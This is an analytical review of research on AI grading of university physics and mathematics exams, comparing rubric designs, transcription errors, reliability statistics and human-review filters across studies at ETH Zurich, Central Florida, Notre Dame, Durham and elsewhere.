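Mathpix, a commercial program for reading mathematical handwriting, then converted the pages into LaTeX, a typesetting code for equations. It left a cropped image wherever its reading was uncertain or it found a drawing. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, replaced each of these images with text. GPT-4-32k, a text-only version that accepts long prompts, then graded the result.

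The conversion lost or distorted a lot. GPT-4V sometimes transcribed working that a student had crossed out. One student drew the engine's cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy, and GPT-4V described it as probably some kind of diagram, with an axis that might show distance.

GPT-4-32k graded each solution ten times. The researchers used the mean as the score and the standard deviation as a measure of confidence. A script checked that every reply contained all the required numbers and that no number exceeded the points available. If a reply failed the check, the script resent the prompt.

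Kortemeyer and colleagues compared four workflows, which differed mainly in how much detail they asked for. In the most detailed one, the grader received a table of 22 rubric items for the 15-point reactor problem and returned a score for each. Some items were small, such as half a point for looking up the right enthalpy. Another workflow replaced the rubric with a sample solution and asked for a percentage for each of the problem's five parts. A coarser version asked only for a total. The fourth workflow also graded by parts, but GPT-4V read whole pages without help from Mathpix. Its readings varied a lot, so it read each page five times, and the grader scored each reading five times. This took so much computing that the researchers stopped after 20 exams.

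### Agreement on totals and on single items

Kortemeyer and colleagues measure agreement between GPT-4 and the assistants by R², the square of Pearson's correlation. On the reactor problem, R² was 0.58 for the 22-item rubric, 0.56 for grading by parts and 0.43 for a single total. An R² of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of 0.76, above the 0.70 that testing organisations often require, but they consider even an R² of 0.7 unacceptable for a high-stakes exam. They had GPT-4 grade the whole exam only by parts, which gave an R² of 0.46.

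Keeping only the solutions on which the ten gradings were similar improved agreement. With about half of the exams left, R² on the reactor problem rose to roughly 0.7 for both the detailed rubric and grading by parts. But all ten gradings used the same conversion of the student's handwriting, so when that conversion failed, all ten gave low scores and the result looked reliable. Some of these badly underrated solutions remained even under the strictest limit on how much the gradings could differ.

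The assistants had also passed 95% of the students whom the AI passed. But the AI passed only half of the students whom the assistants had passed, so a human would have to check every failing grade.

GPT-4's scores on single rubric items correlated only weakly with the assistants' scores for the same items, and much more strongly with its own scores for other items. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was grading holistically, with a limited ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones in the same solution.

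One solution printed in full in the paper shows how errors on individual items can cancel out in the total. The assistants gave it 11.5 points, and the AI's average was 11.54. But the AI gave a total of 2.7 points on average across five items that the assistants had marked as worth nothing, and withheld almost the same amount on items that they had given full credit. One of the five was the energy balance, the main physical idea in the part about cooling the reactor. The assistants gave it 0 out of 1, and the AI gave it 0.92. Feedback based on the AI's item scores would therefore have misled the student about what went wrong.

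### Did the detailed rubric make grading worse?

Kortemeyer and colleagues conclude that using a detailed rubric for a whole problem leads to bookkeeping errors and failed gradings. With the 22-item rubric, many gradings failed and the ten scores for a solution varied more, but that rubric still had the highest R² of the workflows they ran on all 252 exams.

The best-supported explanation for the failures is that GPT-4-32k had trouble keeping track of rubric items and points. With the detailed rubric, it left out rows or awarded more points than an item was worth so often that the researchers did not use that rubric on the other three problems. Failures were much rarer when the model had only five parts to track. They were rarest when it had to give a single total, though it still graded part by part and often added the points incorrectly. In one reply it awarded 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5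 points and gave the sum as 11.5 instead of 11. The researchers recommend using ordinary software for the addition and giving the model the rubric items for one part at a time.

Small errors on 22 items might also add up, although independent errors would partly cancel. For the solution above, independent variation in the item scores would give the total a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 2.7 points, and the ten totals ranged from 5.5 to 14.5. When the model graded one item harshly in a run, it tended to grade many others harshly too. When it graded the same solution by parts, the standard deviation was only 1.2.

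This seems to be less of a problem with newer models. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, had OpenAI's o4-mini grade a 46-part exam five times. Scores for a single part typically varied by 0.25 points between runs. Independent variation of that size would give a standard deviation of 1.7 points for the total, close to the 1.9 they observed. The ICC between runs was 0.84 for single parts and 0.97 for totals, so in this case most of the errors on single parts did cancel in the total.

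A third possible explanation is that a detailed rubric makes the grader search for evidence that may be anywhere on the page. A student may never write down a value from a table on its own, only as part of a later equation. A follow-up with the same exam, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024), provides some indirect evidence on this. Kortemeyer and Nöhl rewrote rubric items that had produced odd statistics, in some cases telling the model to accept a number that appeared inside another equation. After two rounds of rewriting, agreement with the assistants fell slightly. Other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't rule the explanation out, but telling the model where to look was clearly not enough to raise agreement.

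Grading with detailed and loose rubrics can also lead to different mistakes. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes once with a point-by-point rubric and once with a more flexible one that allowed for unusual methods. Taking the higher of the two scores gave a lower mean absolute error against the assistants' marks than either rubric alone. Experiments in introductory physics courses have found that a finer rubric can also help.

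### Deciding which grades to trust

In their follow-up, Kortemeyer and Nöhl used GPT-4o to read the pages and GPT-4-Turbo to grade them one part at a time. They wanted to find out which of the AI's decisions they could accept without a human check. They could not use the reference scores to decide this, because in real use nobody would have those scores yet.

They used item response theory, a set of statistical models that link a student's ability to the chance of earning each item. In the version they chose, that chance is

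p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a, its discrimination, shows how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. A computer program estimates all of these from the complete table of AI scores. If s is the share of credit that the AI gave a student for an item, the uncertainty of that decision is

u = |p − s|

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a strong student with θ = 1 has an 82% chance of earning the credit. If the AI awards full credit, u is 0.18. If it awards no credit, u is 0.82 and the decision looks suspicious. For a weak student with θ = −1, these values are reversed, and full credit looks suspicious.

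The filter accepts a decision if u is below a chosen limit. A stricter form also sends a human every item the AI marked wrong, so the AI can award points but never refuse them. An item counts as correct if the AI gave it more than a set share of the credit, such as 10%.

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used a similar filter with a newer model, GPT-5, on 342 exams. The table shows how much work humans still had to do in each study.

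| Exam and grader | What the filter sent to humans | R² for the rest | Left to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics, GPT-4-Turbo | Surprising scores | 0.72 | 20% |
| | Surprising scores and all items marked wrong | 0.91 | 50% |
| | The same, with stricter limits | 0.96 | 79% |
| | The same, with the strictest limits | 0.98 | 97% |
| Calculus, GPT-5 | Nothing | 0.85 | 0% |
| | Surprising scores | 0.89 | 19% |
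| | Surprising scores and all items marked wrong | 0.95 | about 70% |

Grading of the thermodynamics exam improved most when the AI was not allowed to mark anything wrong. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that items the AI marked correct were very probably correct, but that it was less reliable when it marked items wrong.

The R² values in the table may make the strict filters look better than they are. When only items marked correct get through, the AI's total for a student is the number of points those items are worth. Students with many accepted items then tend to have high totals from both graders, and students with few tend to have low ones, even if the AI is often wrong. If the number of accepted one-point items were spread evenly between 5 and 30, and the assistants would have refused one in four of them at random, R² would still be about 0.91. R² alone therefore can't show that errors were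 rarer than that in the thermodynamics study, but the slope of the regression line, which was also close to 1, suggests that they were.

The filter also uses only the AI's own scores, so it can only detect scores that don't fit the pattern of the others. Two rubric items for the reactor problem contained copying errors, and two others required a correct explanation without stating it, but none of the four stood out. The filter also assigned surprisingly high confidence to scores for the engine diagram, a kind of task on which the 2024 study had found no correlation between the AI's scores and the assistants'. GPT-4o may have read the drawings better, but consistent misreading could produce equally high confidence.

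A correct score can look suspicious when a good student makes an unusual mistake. In the calculus exam, an otherwise strong student made a sign error when calculating a determinant. The assistant took off the point for that step but gave credit for later work that followed correctly from the wrong value. GPT-5 gave one point where the assistant had given two, because it generally could not handle carried-forward errors. The filter flagged the solution for human review only because the student had done so well elsewhere. A weaker student with the same sign error might have lost the point without anyone checking.

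### Misreading the page and misapplying the rubric

GPT-4's results from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that grading scanned exams from start to finish became practical only with the models of late 2025. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) compared his own marks for 20 handwritten computer graphics exams with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation was 0.97 and the mean absolute error was 0.85 marks out of 20, but agreement was noticeably worse on drawings.

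In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) examined 600 photographed solutions to five questions from courses in numerical methods and dynamics. To find the source of grading errors, they read the model's transcription and reasons whenever it disagreed with the instructors on a rubric item. They classified the error as a transcription error if the model had missed, invented or misread something that mattered for the item, and as a rubric-application error if it had read the work correctly but failed to follow the rubric.

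The best of the three models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of items, and misreading caused 87% of its errors. Both figures seem to be unweighted averages over the five questions. Most of the errors were on the two dynamics questions, both from proctored exams, where misreading caused 71% and 75% of errors. If every error is counted equally, misreading caused about three quarters of the total.

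On one question, 76% of the errors made by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came from misapplying the rubric rather than misreading. The question had two acceptable answers, a vector and its negative, and the rubric explicitly allowed both, but GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise the negative as correct.

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct test. It includes 513 handwritten solutions to circuit homework, with transcriptions that experts checked against the originals. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader throughout and changed only the transcription it received. The experts' rubric distinguishes mistakes in equations, method, units and calculation, as well as missing work, and sets a deduction for each. The table shows how often the grader agreed with the experts on whether a solution contained any mistake, and how often it also matched every type of mistake and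 every deduction.

| Who transcribed the page | Who graded it | Any mistake? | Exact types and deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | GPT-5.1 | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| No transcription | Graduate assistant | 83.6% | 81.3% |

When GPT-5.1 read the solutions itself, its deductions failed to match the experts' exactly on 38% of them. Perfect transcriptions reduced this to about 26%, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement remained without reading errors. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions with perfect ones made almost no difference. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably over judgements on which competent people differ, since the graduate assistant also failed to match the experts on 19% of solutions.

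The two studies point to different main causes, probably because their graders had different jobs. Levine and colleagues mostly asked the grader whether a specific step was present and correct, and many of their photographs were blurred or rotated. Sun and colleagues asked the grader to classify every mistake and choose the right deduction, which leaves much more room for error even when the grader reads the page correctly. With current models, misreading is the larger problem when the rubric is specific and the images are poor, while misapplying the rubric is the larger problem when a strong model does the reading and the grader has to judge how serious a mistake is.

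Some reading errors make a solution look better than it is. Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini occasionally corrected a student's mathematical mistake while transcribing it. Telling the model not to do this reduced the problem to less than 2% of their samples. The same model sometimes filled a blank answer box with a complete solution. In the study by Levine and colleagues, models given poor images sometimes invented text that resembled the reference solution, and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly awarded items 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld them. These errors are especially harmful when the rubric is supposed to measure reasoning, because they remove the student's mistake before the solution is graded.

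When the AI misread a drawing, the student more often lost points. In the chemistry exam, one student correctly sketched how electrons occupy two energy levels, but the AI mistook the arrow of the energy axis for an extra electron and gave the sketch no credit.

Many reading errors don't affect the score. Gemini 3 Pro made at least one error in 38% of its transcriptions of the circuit homework, but only 7.6% of its errors led to a wrong grade, often because no rubric item depended on the misread part. Grades can therefore agree even when the model has misread much of the page. Sun and colleagues expect this to matter more as automated graders start giving detailed feedback on each step.

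They also tried to catch the reading errors that do affect grades. In a set of 821 other solutions, they rechecked every one that had lost points, using a model they had told about common reading errors. If the model flagged a possible error with low confidence, a teaching assistant graded the solution. With GPT-5.1 as the reader, exact agreement with the experts rose from 67% to 76%, and the assistant had to grade only 4.4% of the solutions. Since the procedure rechecked only solutions that had lost points, it could not catch a student's mistake that the reader had silently corrected in a solution with full marks.

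## Changing the rubric: two experiments in introductory physics courses

When students type their answers, graders don't have to decipher handwriting, and the effect of a rubric's wording is easier to see. For *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) collected typed answers in an introductory mechanics course at the University of Central Florida. On each of three exam questions, students chose or entered an answer and then explained in words how they reached it. Two humans and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the explanations on three yes-or-no items.

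### Three yes-or-no items

| Question | Responses | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers on frictionless slides of different shapes | 96 | Mentions conservation of energy or the work–energy theorem | Says why it applies, e.g. the slide is smooth | Says that potential energy becomes kinetic energy, or an equivalent |
| A ball and a spring in a tube | 83 | Uses conservation of mechanical energy | Includes both gravitational and elastic potential energy | Adjusts the height in mgh for the spring's compression |
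| Two boulders that collide and stick together | 77 | Splits the second boulder's momentum into x and y components | Conserves momentum separately in x and y | Finds the final speed with the Pythagorean theorem |

None of the rubric items covers arithmetic. Chen and Wan argue that an introductory course is mainly about choosing and applying the right principle, and that language models are unreliable at checking algebra. They left out ten correct solutions to the boulder question that used the law of cosines, because the rubric items did not fit that method.

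Some rubric items reward mentioning an idea more than using it in an argument. A student could earn all three points on the slide question by writing that energy is conserved because the slide is smooth, so potential energy turns into kinetic energy, without saying what this means for the swimmers' speeds. Chen and Wan warn that students who know an AI is grading may learn to write key phrases.

The prompt described GPT-4o as a college physics teacher and included the problem, the rubric, the grading instructions and one student's response. GPT-4o had to discuss each rubric item before awarding 0 or 1, so that its reasons could influence the grade, and then end with a list of the grades, such as {1,0,1}. A script resent the prompt if the list was missing, which happened 3 to 10 times per hundred responses.

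Chen and Wan gave GPT-4o no reference solution and no scored examples. Earlier studies had found that a reference solution can lead a model to reject other correct ways of expressing an idea. Scored examples take time to prepare and make every prompt longer and more expensive. Each example also illustrates only one kind of answer, whereas a sentence added to the rubric can cover many.

GPT-4o graded each response five times, and Chen and Wan used the most common result. The table shows how often two graders gave the same points on all three items, with the best version of the rubric for each question.

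| Question | Two humans | GPT-4o with each human | GPT-4o differed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 74.0% | 78.1% and 71.9% | 13.5% |
| Spring | 72.3% | 81.9% and 77.1% | 8.4% |
| Boulders | 70.1% | 66.2% and 76.6% | 16.9% |

This measure is strict because graders who award {1,0,1} and {1,1,0} count as disagreeing even though both totals are 2. On single items, the human graders agreed 87% to 91% of the time. Given how many students earned each item, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8 for the slides and 0.7 for the other two questions.

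GPT-4o therefore agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. For the boulders, though, a grading assistant and an experienced instructor had matched on only 62.3% of the responses. To get a reasonable baseline, Chen and Wan had a second experienced instructor grade all the responses again and left the assistant's grades out of the analysis.

### Rewriting items around the model's mistakes

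GPT-4o did not reach this level with the instructors' original wording. Chen and Wan first added explanations of what counts for each item, such as a list of equations that express conservation of energy. For the spring and boulder questions, they then revised the explanations after looking at the responses that GPT-4o had graded differently from both humans. The table shows how often GPT-4o differed from both humans in a single run.

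| Wording of the items | Slides | Spring | Boulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short items | 22.9% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| With explanations written in advance | 14.6% | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| With explanations rewritten after seeing errors | not tried | 9.6% | 18.2% |

The 19.5% for the boulders came from a lucky run. Five more runs with the short items averaged 27%, compared with about 20% for five runs with the rewritten explanations. The explanations written in advance did not help on this question, possibly because they emphasised certain ways of writing the equations so much that GPT-4o rejected others.

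On the spring question, GPT-4o wrongly took off a point when some students left out the final elastic energy because it was zero. It also misgraded some students who measured height from a different level, which put the two parts of the gravitational energy on opposite sides of the equation. Chen and Wan suggest that a human grader works out what the student was probably thinking, while a language model mostly compares the student's words with those of the rubric. A physics teacher who sees ½mv² = mgh knows that the student is using conservation of energy, but the model may need explicit instructions to make that connection.

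The new wording for the spring question reduced the number of responses on which GPT-4o differed from both humans from 18 to 8. That is a gain of only ten responses, and Chen and Wan tested the wording on the same 83 responses whose errors had prompted it, so it might do less well with next year's students. Rewritten rubrics, including those for Olympiad questions in *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), need to be checked on new responses.

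The rewritten third item also requires less physics than the original appeared to. The original required an expression similar to mg(h + L − L₀), where L and L₀ are lengths of the spring. The new one gives the point for any sign that the student modified h, even if they changed the height by the wrong amount. The human graders may well have been marking this way already, which would explain why agreement rose.

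### Using repeated runs to flag doubtful grades

Chen and Wan also used the five runs to decide which grades a human should check. They measured how much the runs differed by their normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 5

where pᵢ is the share of the runs that gave result i, such as {1,0,1}. If all five runs agree, H is 0, and if all five differ, it is 1. A four-to-one split gives 0.31 and a three-to-two split gives 0.42. A limit of 0.4 therefore flags every response on which fewer than four runs agreed.

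With the best rubric for each question, this limit flagged 39 of the 256 responses. GPT-4o's most common result differed from both humans' results on 33 responses, and 14 of those were among the 39 flagged. Checking 39 responses at random would have found about five of the 33. Flagging every response on which the runs disagreed at all would have found 22, but the instructor would have had to check 68 responses. On the remaining 11, all five runs gave the same result, so repeating the grading could not reveal the errors, as at ETH Zurich.

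Whether a result matches either human grader's does not establish whether it is correct. It would be useful to know how often a third instructor would differ from the first two, but Chen and Wan do not report this, even though three people graded the boulder question.

Having the model grade 100 responses five times and write feedback for the students cost about $5. In *Artificial Intelligence Makes the Grade*, Curtis estimates that an instructor would spend 15 or 20 minutes per 100 responses, compared with two or three hours grading them all by hand. That estimate doesn't seem to include the time needed to find the model's errors and rewrite the rubric. Chen and Wan used two complete sets of human grades to do this.

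The feedback was weakest for low-scoring students, who needed it most. Two instructors rated 60 messages, and one thought eight needed to be mostly or completely rewritten. Six of those eight were for students who had earned no more than one point. These messages typically listed what the student had left out and did not address what the student had written.

### A holistic rubric and a checklist for one projectile problem

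Chen and Wan kept the yes-or-no format and changed only the wording. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) compared a holistic rubric with a checklist at the University of Notre Dame. They used handwritten exam solutions, which GPT-4o read directly as images.

In the exam problem, someone throws a stone from the top of a 40 m high library at 20 m/s, 30° above the horizontal. Students had to find how long the stone takes to reach the ground, its velocity when it lands, and whether it lands in a pool that starts 50 m from the library and is 200 m long. (It lands in the pool after about 4.1 s, roughly 70 m from the library, at 34 m/s and 60° below the horizontal.)

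Four experienced instructors wrote both rubrics together, practised on other responses, and then graded independently. In round one, they scored ten responses with the holistic rubric, giving 0 to 3 points for each of six skills. To get a 3 for identifying principles, for example, a student must always start from a clearly stated principle or equation.

In round two, the instructors scored ten different responses with the checklist, whose 20 points are tied to specific parts of the problem. Students earn the points for identifying principles by recognising that the vertical acceleration is g and the horizontal acceleration is zero.

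The table gives the ICC for each skill, first among the four instructors and then with GPT-4o added. In round two, GPT-4o graded at four temperature settings, so the last column gives a range. The two rubrics define some of the skills differently.

| Skill | Holistic, instructors | Holistic, with GPT-4o | Checklist, instructors | Checklist, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising constant acceleration | 0.93 | 0.90 | – | – |
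| Choosing equations of motion | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Converting between forms of a vector | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Extracting information from the problem | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Identifying principles | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Interpreting the result | – | – | 1.00 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Total score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90–0.92 |

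Tang and colleagues conclude that a clear, detailed rubric matters more for reliable AI scoring than the prompt or the temperature. The largest change in the table, for identifying principles, seems to support this. But the holistic rubric gave credit for stating the principle behind each step, and the checklist for using the right accelerations. Graders can agree more easily on whether a student used the right accelerations, but that is weaker evidence of whether the student can justify a solution.

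The checklist also gives five of its 20 points for extracting information, such as writing down that v = 20 m/s and θ = 30°, and only two for algebra and calculation. The instructors agreed least about mathematics under both rubrics, even though a calculation is either right or wrong. The holistic level descriptions combine mathematical errors with how clearly the student set out the work. The checklist gives credit for correct numerical calculations but has no rule for carried-forward errors. With only two points available, even a few disagreements of this kind would lower the ICC considerably.

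### One grader or the average of several

Tang and colleagues describe their ICCs as the reliability of the average score across all graders. That would make the comparison with GPT-4o misleading, because an average over five graders is usually more reliable than an average over four, even if the fifth is slightly worse than the others. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average over k graders into that of a single grader:

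single-grader ICC = ICC / (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

Applying it to the round-one totals would reduce the value for four instructors from 0.88 to 0.65, and the value for five graders from 0.89 to 0.62. Adding GPT-4o would then appear to have lowered the agreement.

But the published scores show that this correction is unnecessary. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the absolute-agreement formula for a single grader as

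ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSG − MSE))

where n is the number of responses. MSB, MSG and MSE are the mean squares from an analysis of variance, which reflect differences between responses, differences between graders and leftover error. For the four instructors in round one they are 96.1, 5.9 and 3.0, so

ICC = 93.1 / (96.1 + 9.0 + 1.1) = 0.88

With GPT-4o included, the same formula gives 0.89. Both results match the reported values, so the reported values are single-grader ICCs. The ICC for the average of the four instructors would be 0.97. The round-two means and standard deviations also reproduce the reported 0.94 as a single-grader ICC, so the reported figures can be compared directly.

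Adding GPT-4o to the four instructors is still a weak test of GPT-4o, because six of the ten pairs among the five graders consist of two instructors. If the ICC is 0.94 for the instructors alone and 0.90 to 0.92 for all five graders, the agreement between GPT-4o and an instructor is probably about 0.84 to 0.89.

The scores themselves are more informative. In round one, GPT-4o's totals were on average 1.4 points out of 18 away from the instructors' mean. A typical instructor was 1.6 points from the mean of the other three, so by this measure GPT-4o did as well as a colleague. But it gave full marks to six of the ten responses, and all four instructors gave full marks to only one. One of the six had received 16, 16, 14 and 11 from the instructors. (The published table also contains a total of 20 from one instructor, which is impossible on an 18-point rubric.)

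In round two, GPT-4o was again 1.4 points from the instructors' mean at the same temperature, now out of 20. Each of its scores was now an average over four runs, which should have improved its accuracy somewhat even without a better rubric. The instructors improved more clearly, with the typical spread of their scores for one response falling from 1.8 points out of 18 to 1.4 out of 20. This suggests that the checklist helped people more than GPT-4o. But the instructors' improvement may also have other causes, since they had more practice by then and three of the ten new responses were perfect.

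### Solutions in the middle of the range

Partial credit matters most for solutions that fall between nearly perfect and nearly empty. For these, Tang and colleagues report that the instructors' ICC rose from 0.28 with the holistic rubric to 0.89 with the checklist. They attribute the increase to explicit criteria, which leave less to interpretation.

The round-one group had only three responses. The scores for students 4, 6 and 10 reproduce the reported ICC of 0.28. The instructors' mean scores for these students were close together, at 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25. Similar quality among responses lowers an ICC even if the graders disagree no more than usual. One instructor was also consistently harsher on these three.

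Tang and colleagues do not give the size of the round-two group, but the published scores fit the reported values if the group contained only two responses, from students 17 and 20. The instructors' mean scores for these two were 14.5 and 6.75 out of 20. With a gap that large, the ICC will be high unless the graders disagree very widely.

The instructors' scores for a single middle-level response had a typical spread of 2.1 points out of 18 in round one and 1.9 out of 20 in round two. If they had disagreed as much in round two as in round one, the gap between round two's two solutions would still have given an ICC of about 0.85. Nearly all of the rise from 0.28 to 0.89 therefore comes from which responses were in each group. The checklist may have helped a little, but five responses are far too few to show how much.

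### Adding an example and changing the temperature

In round two, Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o graded better after seeing an example, which was one student's full-mark solution with the four instructors' scores for it. GPT-4o graded every response four times with and without the example at each of four temperatures. The table gives the reported ICC for all five graders and the average distance between GPT-4o's mean score and the instructors' mean, in points out of 20.

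| Temperature | ICC, no example | Distance, no example | ICC, one example | Distance, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 3.0 |

The example roughly doubled GPT-4o's distance from the instructors. The ICC of 0.92 in the bottom row looks like an error in the paper, because the distance at that temperature is about as large as at the others and the published scores give an ICC of about 0.81.

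For the middle-level group, the ICC fell from between 0.77 and 0.90 without the example to between −0.09 and 0.14 with it. Liljequist and colleagues point out that a negative ICC is simply a poor estimate, which can easily happen with few subjects. Here the ICC was low because GPT-4o, when given the example, reversed the instructors' ranking of students 17 and 20. It gave student 17 between 3 and 6 points on average, while the instructors' mean was 14.5, and it gave student 20 between 12.5 and 15.75, while the instructors' mean was 6.75.

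Tang and colleagues suggest that a perfect example made GPT-4o look for complete correctness and overlook partial credit. This would explain the low scores for student 17, and for student 18, whose score fell to between 8.75 and 12.5, compared with the instructors' mean of 18. But it doesn't explain why student 20's weak solution gained so many points. Scores for that solution also varied between runs, with standard deviations of around 6 points. Perhaps GPT-4o sometimes confused the example with the solution it was grading, although Tang and colleagues did not test this.

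The experiment used a single example with full marks, so it doesn't show that examples are harmful in general. Chen and Wan review several studies in which examples improved the grading of shorter answers. Tang and colleagues recommend using examples from a range of performance levels, which seems sensible, but they did not try it.

Changing the temperature had no consistent effect on agreement, and a low temperature did not make the grades reliable. Without an example, GPT-4o's four scores for student 17 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 3.1 points at 1.0. An instructor who used only one run could have given this student a very different grade by chance.

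### The checklist at Notre Dame and the detailed rubric at ETH Zurich

Tang and colleagues recommend detailed checklists, which seems to contradict Kortemeyer and colleagues, who blamed their 22-item rubric for bookkeeping errors and failed gradings. The data partly resolve this conflict, because grading with that rubric still matched the human scores slightly better than grading by parts did, and the Notre Dame checklist mainly improved agreement among human graders.

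The graders also had to keep track of different numbers of items. The Notre Dame checklist has 13 entries that carry points, which add up to six skill scores. Chen and Wan asked for only three decisions at a time, compared with 22 in the ETH prompt. Their approach fits the ETH researchers' advice to give the model one part of a detailed rubric at a time.

The models and their inputs differed too: GPT-4o saw the Notre Dame solutions directly, whereas the older ETH grader depended on a faulty transcription.

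No one has directly tested either explanation. A direct test would have the same model grade the same solutions with both kinds of rubric, in one prompt and in several. The Notre Dame comparison changed both the rubric and the responses. Chen and Wan kept the responses the same, and their results suggest that the amount of detail is not the most important factor. Adding explanations to the rubric made GPT-4o grade the boulder question worse, until Chen and Wan replaced those explanations with fewer, better-chosen ones.

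### Which results depend on GPT-4o

Much of what these experiments found about prompts may apply only to GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Such advice can go out of date quickly. In *Achieving Human Level Partial Credit Grading of Written Responses*, Chen and Wan (2024) found that GPT-3.5 graded 20% to 30% more accurately when the prompt made it compare the response explicitly with a detailed rubric. But when they later made GPT-4o follow a strict template for this comparison, quoting the rubric and the student for every item, its grading got worse. On the slide question, it differed from both human graders on 28% of responses with the template and 15% with a looser instruction to compare.

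The damage done by the full-credit example, the small effect of temperature, and the number of items a model can handle in one prompt are also results about GPT-4o. The result for the example depends heavily on three or four solutions.

The findings about rubrics depend less on the model used because they also apply to people. The instructors at Notre Dame agreed much better on whether a student had used the right accelerations than on whether the student had clearly stated a principle. At Central Florida, two people grading with the same three-item rubric disagreed on at least one item in more than a quarter of the responses. A stronger model may need less explanation of what counts as conservation of energy, but someone still has to decide whether an unstated principle, or a height adjusted by the wrong amount, deserves the point.

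## Durham University: marking with a correct solution, a false one or none

The experiments at Central Florida and Notre Dame changed the wording of a rubric. Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University instead changed whether the grader had the official solution, a deliberately wrong one, or none to compare an answer with. A grader that works through the physics itself should detect when the solution is wrong.

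The Durham researchers tested five models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1. They also averaged the models' marks for each answer. All the answers were in digital form, so the models did not have to read handwriting.

| Work | Amount | Human markers | What the models received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durham exam answers | 771 | The examiner who set the question | No solution |
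| School and textbook answers | 1,151 | Three, by majority | No solution, the official one or a false one |
| Essays on the history and philosophy of physics | 55 scripts of five essays | Five, averaged | No guidance, guidance, or guidance and marked samples |
| Plots from a laboratory skills course | 1,400 | Three | A 0–5 scale and the code notebook behind the plot |

### Answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

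GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 school and textbook answers and 355 of the exam answers, and GPT-4 wrote the other 416 exam answers. The researchers didn't use students' answers because Durham's rules barred them from using exam scripts, and the university doesn't use the school and textbook questions in its teaching. The two older models were weak enough at physics to provide a good mix of right and wrong answers. Human markers gave the exam answers 52% of the available marks and the other answers 62%.

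When GPT-3.5 gets a problem wrong, it typically writes a fluent, well-formatted solution with an incorrect number in it. Students are more likely to skip steps, abandon a method halfway or use notation that only their lecturer would recognise. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat their agreement figures as an upper limit on what a teacher could expect with real scripts. They also checked whether the automated graders favoured AI writing in the essays, some of which came from AI models. The graders marked those essays more harshly, which removes the worry that they favoured the exam answers for being AI-written.

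Most of the school and textbook questions are also worth only one or two marks, so they provide little evidence about partial credit. The exam questions, mostly worth three to six marks, are closer to the worked solutions that rubrics are meant to grade.

### Marking with no solution and with the official one

On the exam answers, which the models marked without a solution, their mean absolute error was 0.20 to 0.25 of the available marks. Their marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 to 0.69 with the examiners' marks. Only one examiner marked each answer, so nobody knows how well two examiners would have agreed.

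These correlations pool questions worth different numbers of marks. If Yeadon and colleagues ranked raw marks, some of the agreement came simply from the number of marks available for each question, because even a grader who gave every answer half marks would give more to a six-mark question than to a three-mark one.

For the school and textbook answers, the table shows the error as a share of the available marks, followed by the rank correlation with the human majority.

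| Grader | Error: no solution | Error: official | Error: false | Spearman: no solution | Spearman: official | Spearman: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
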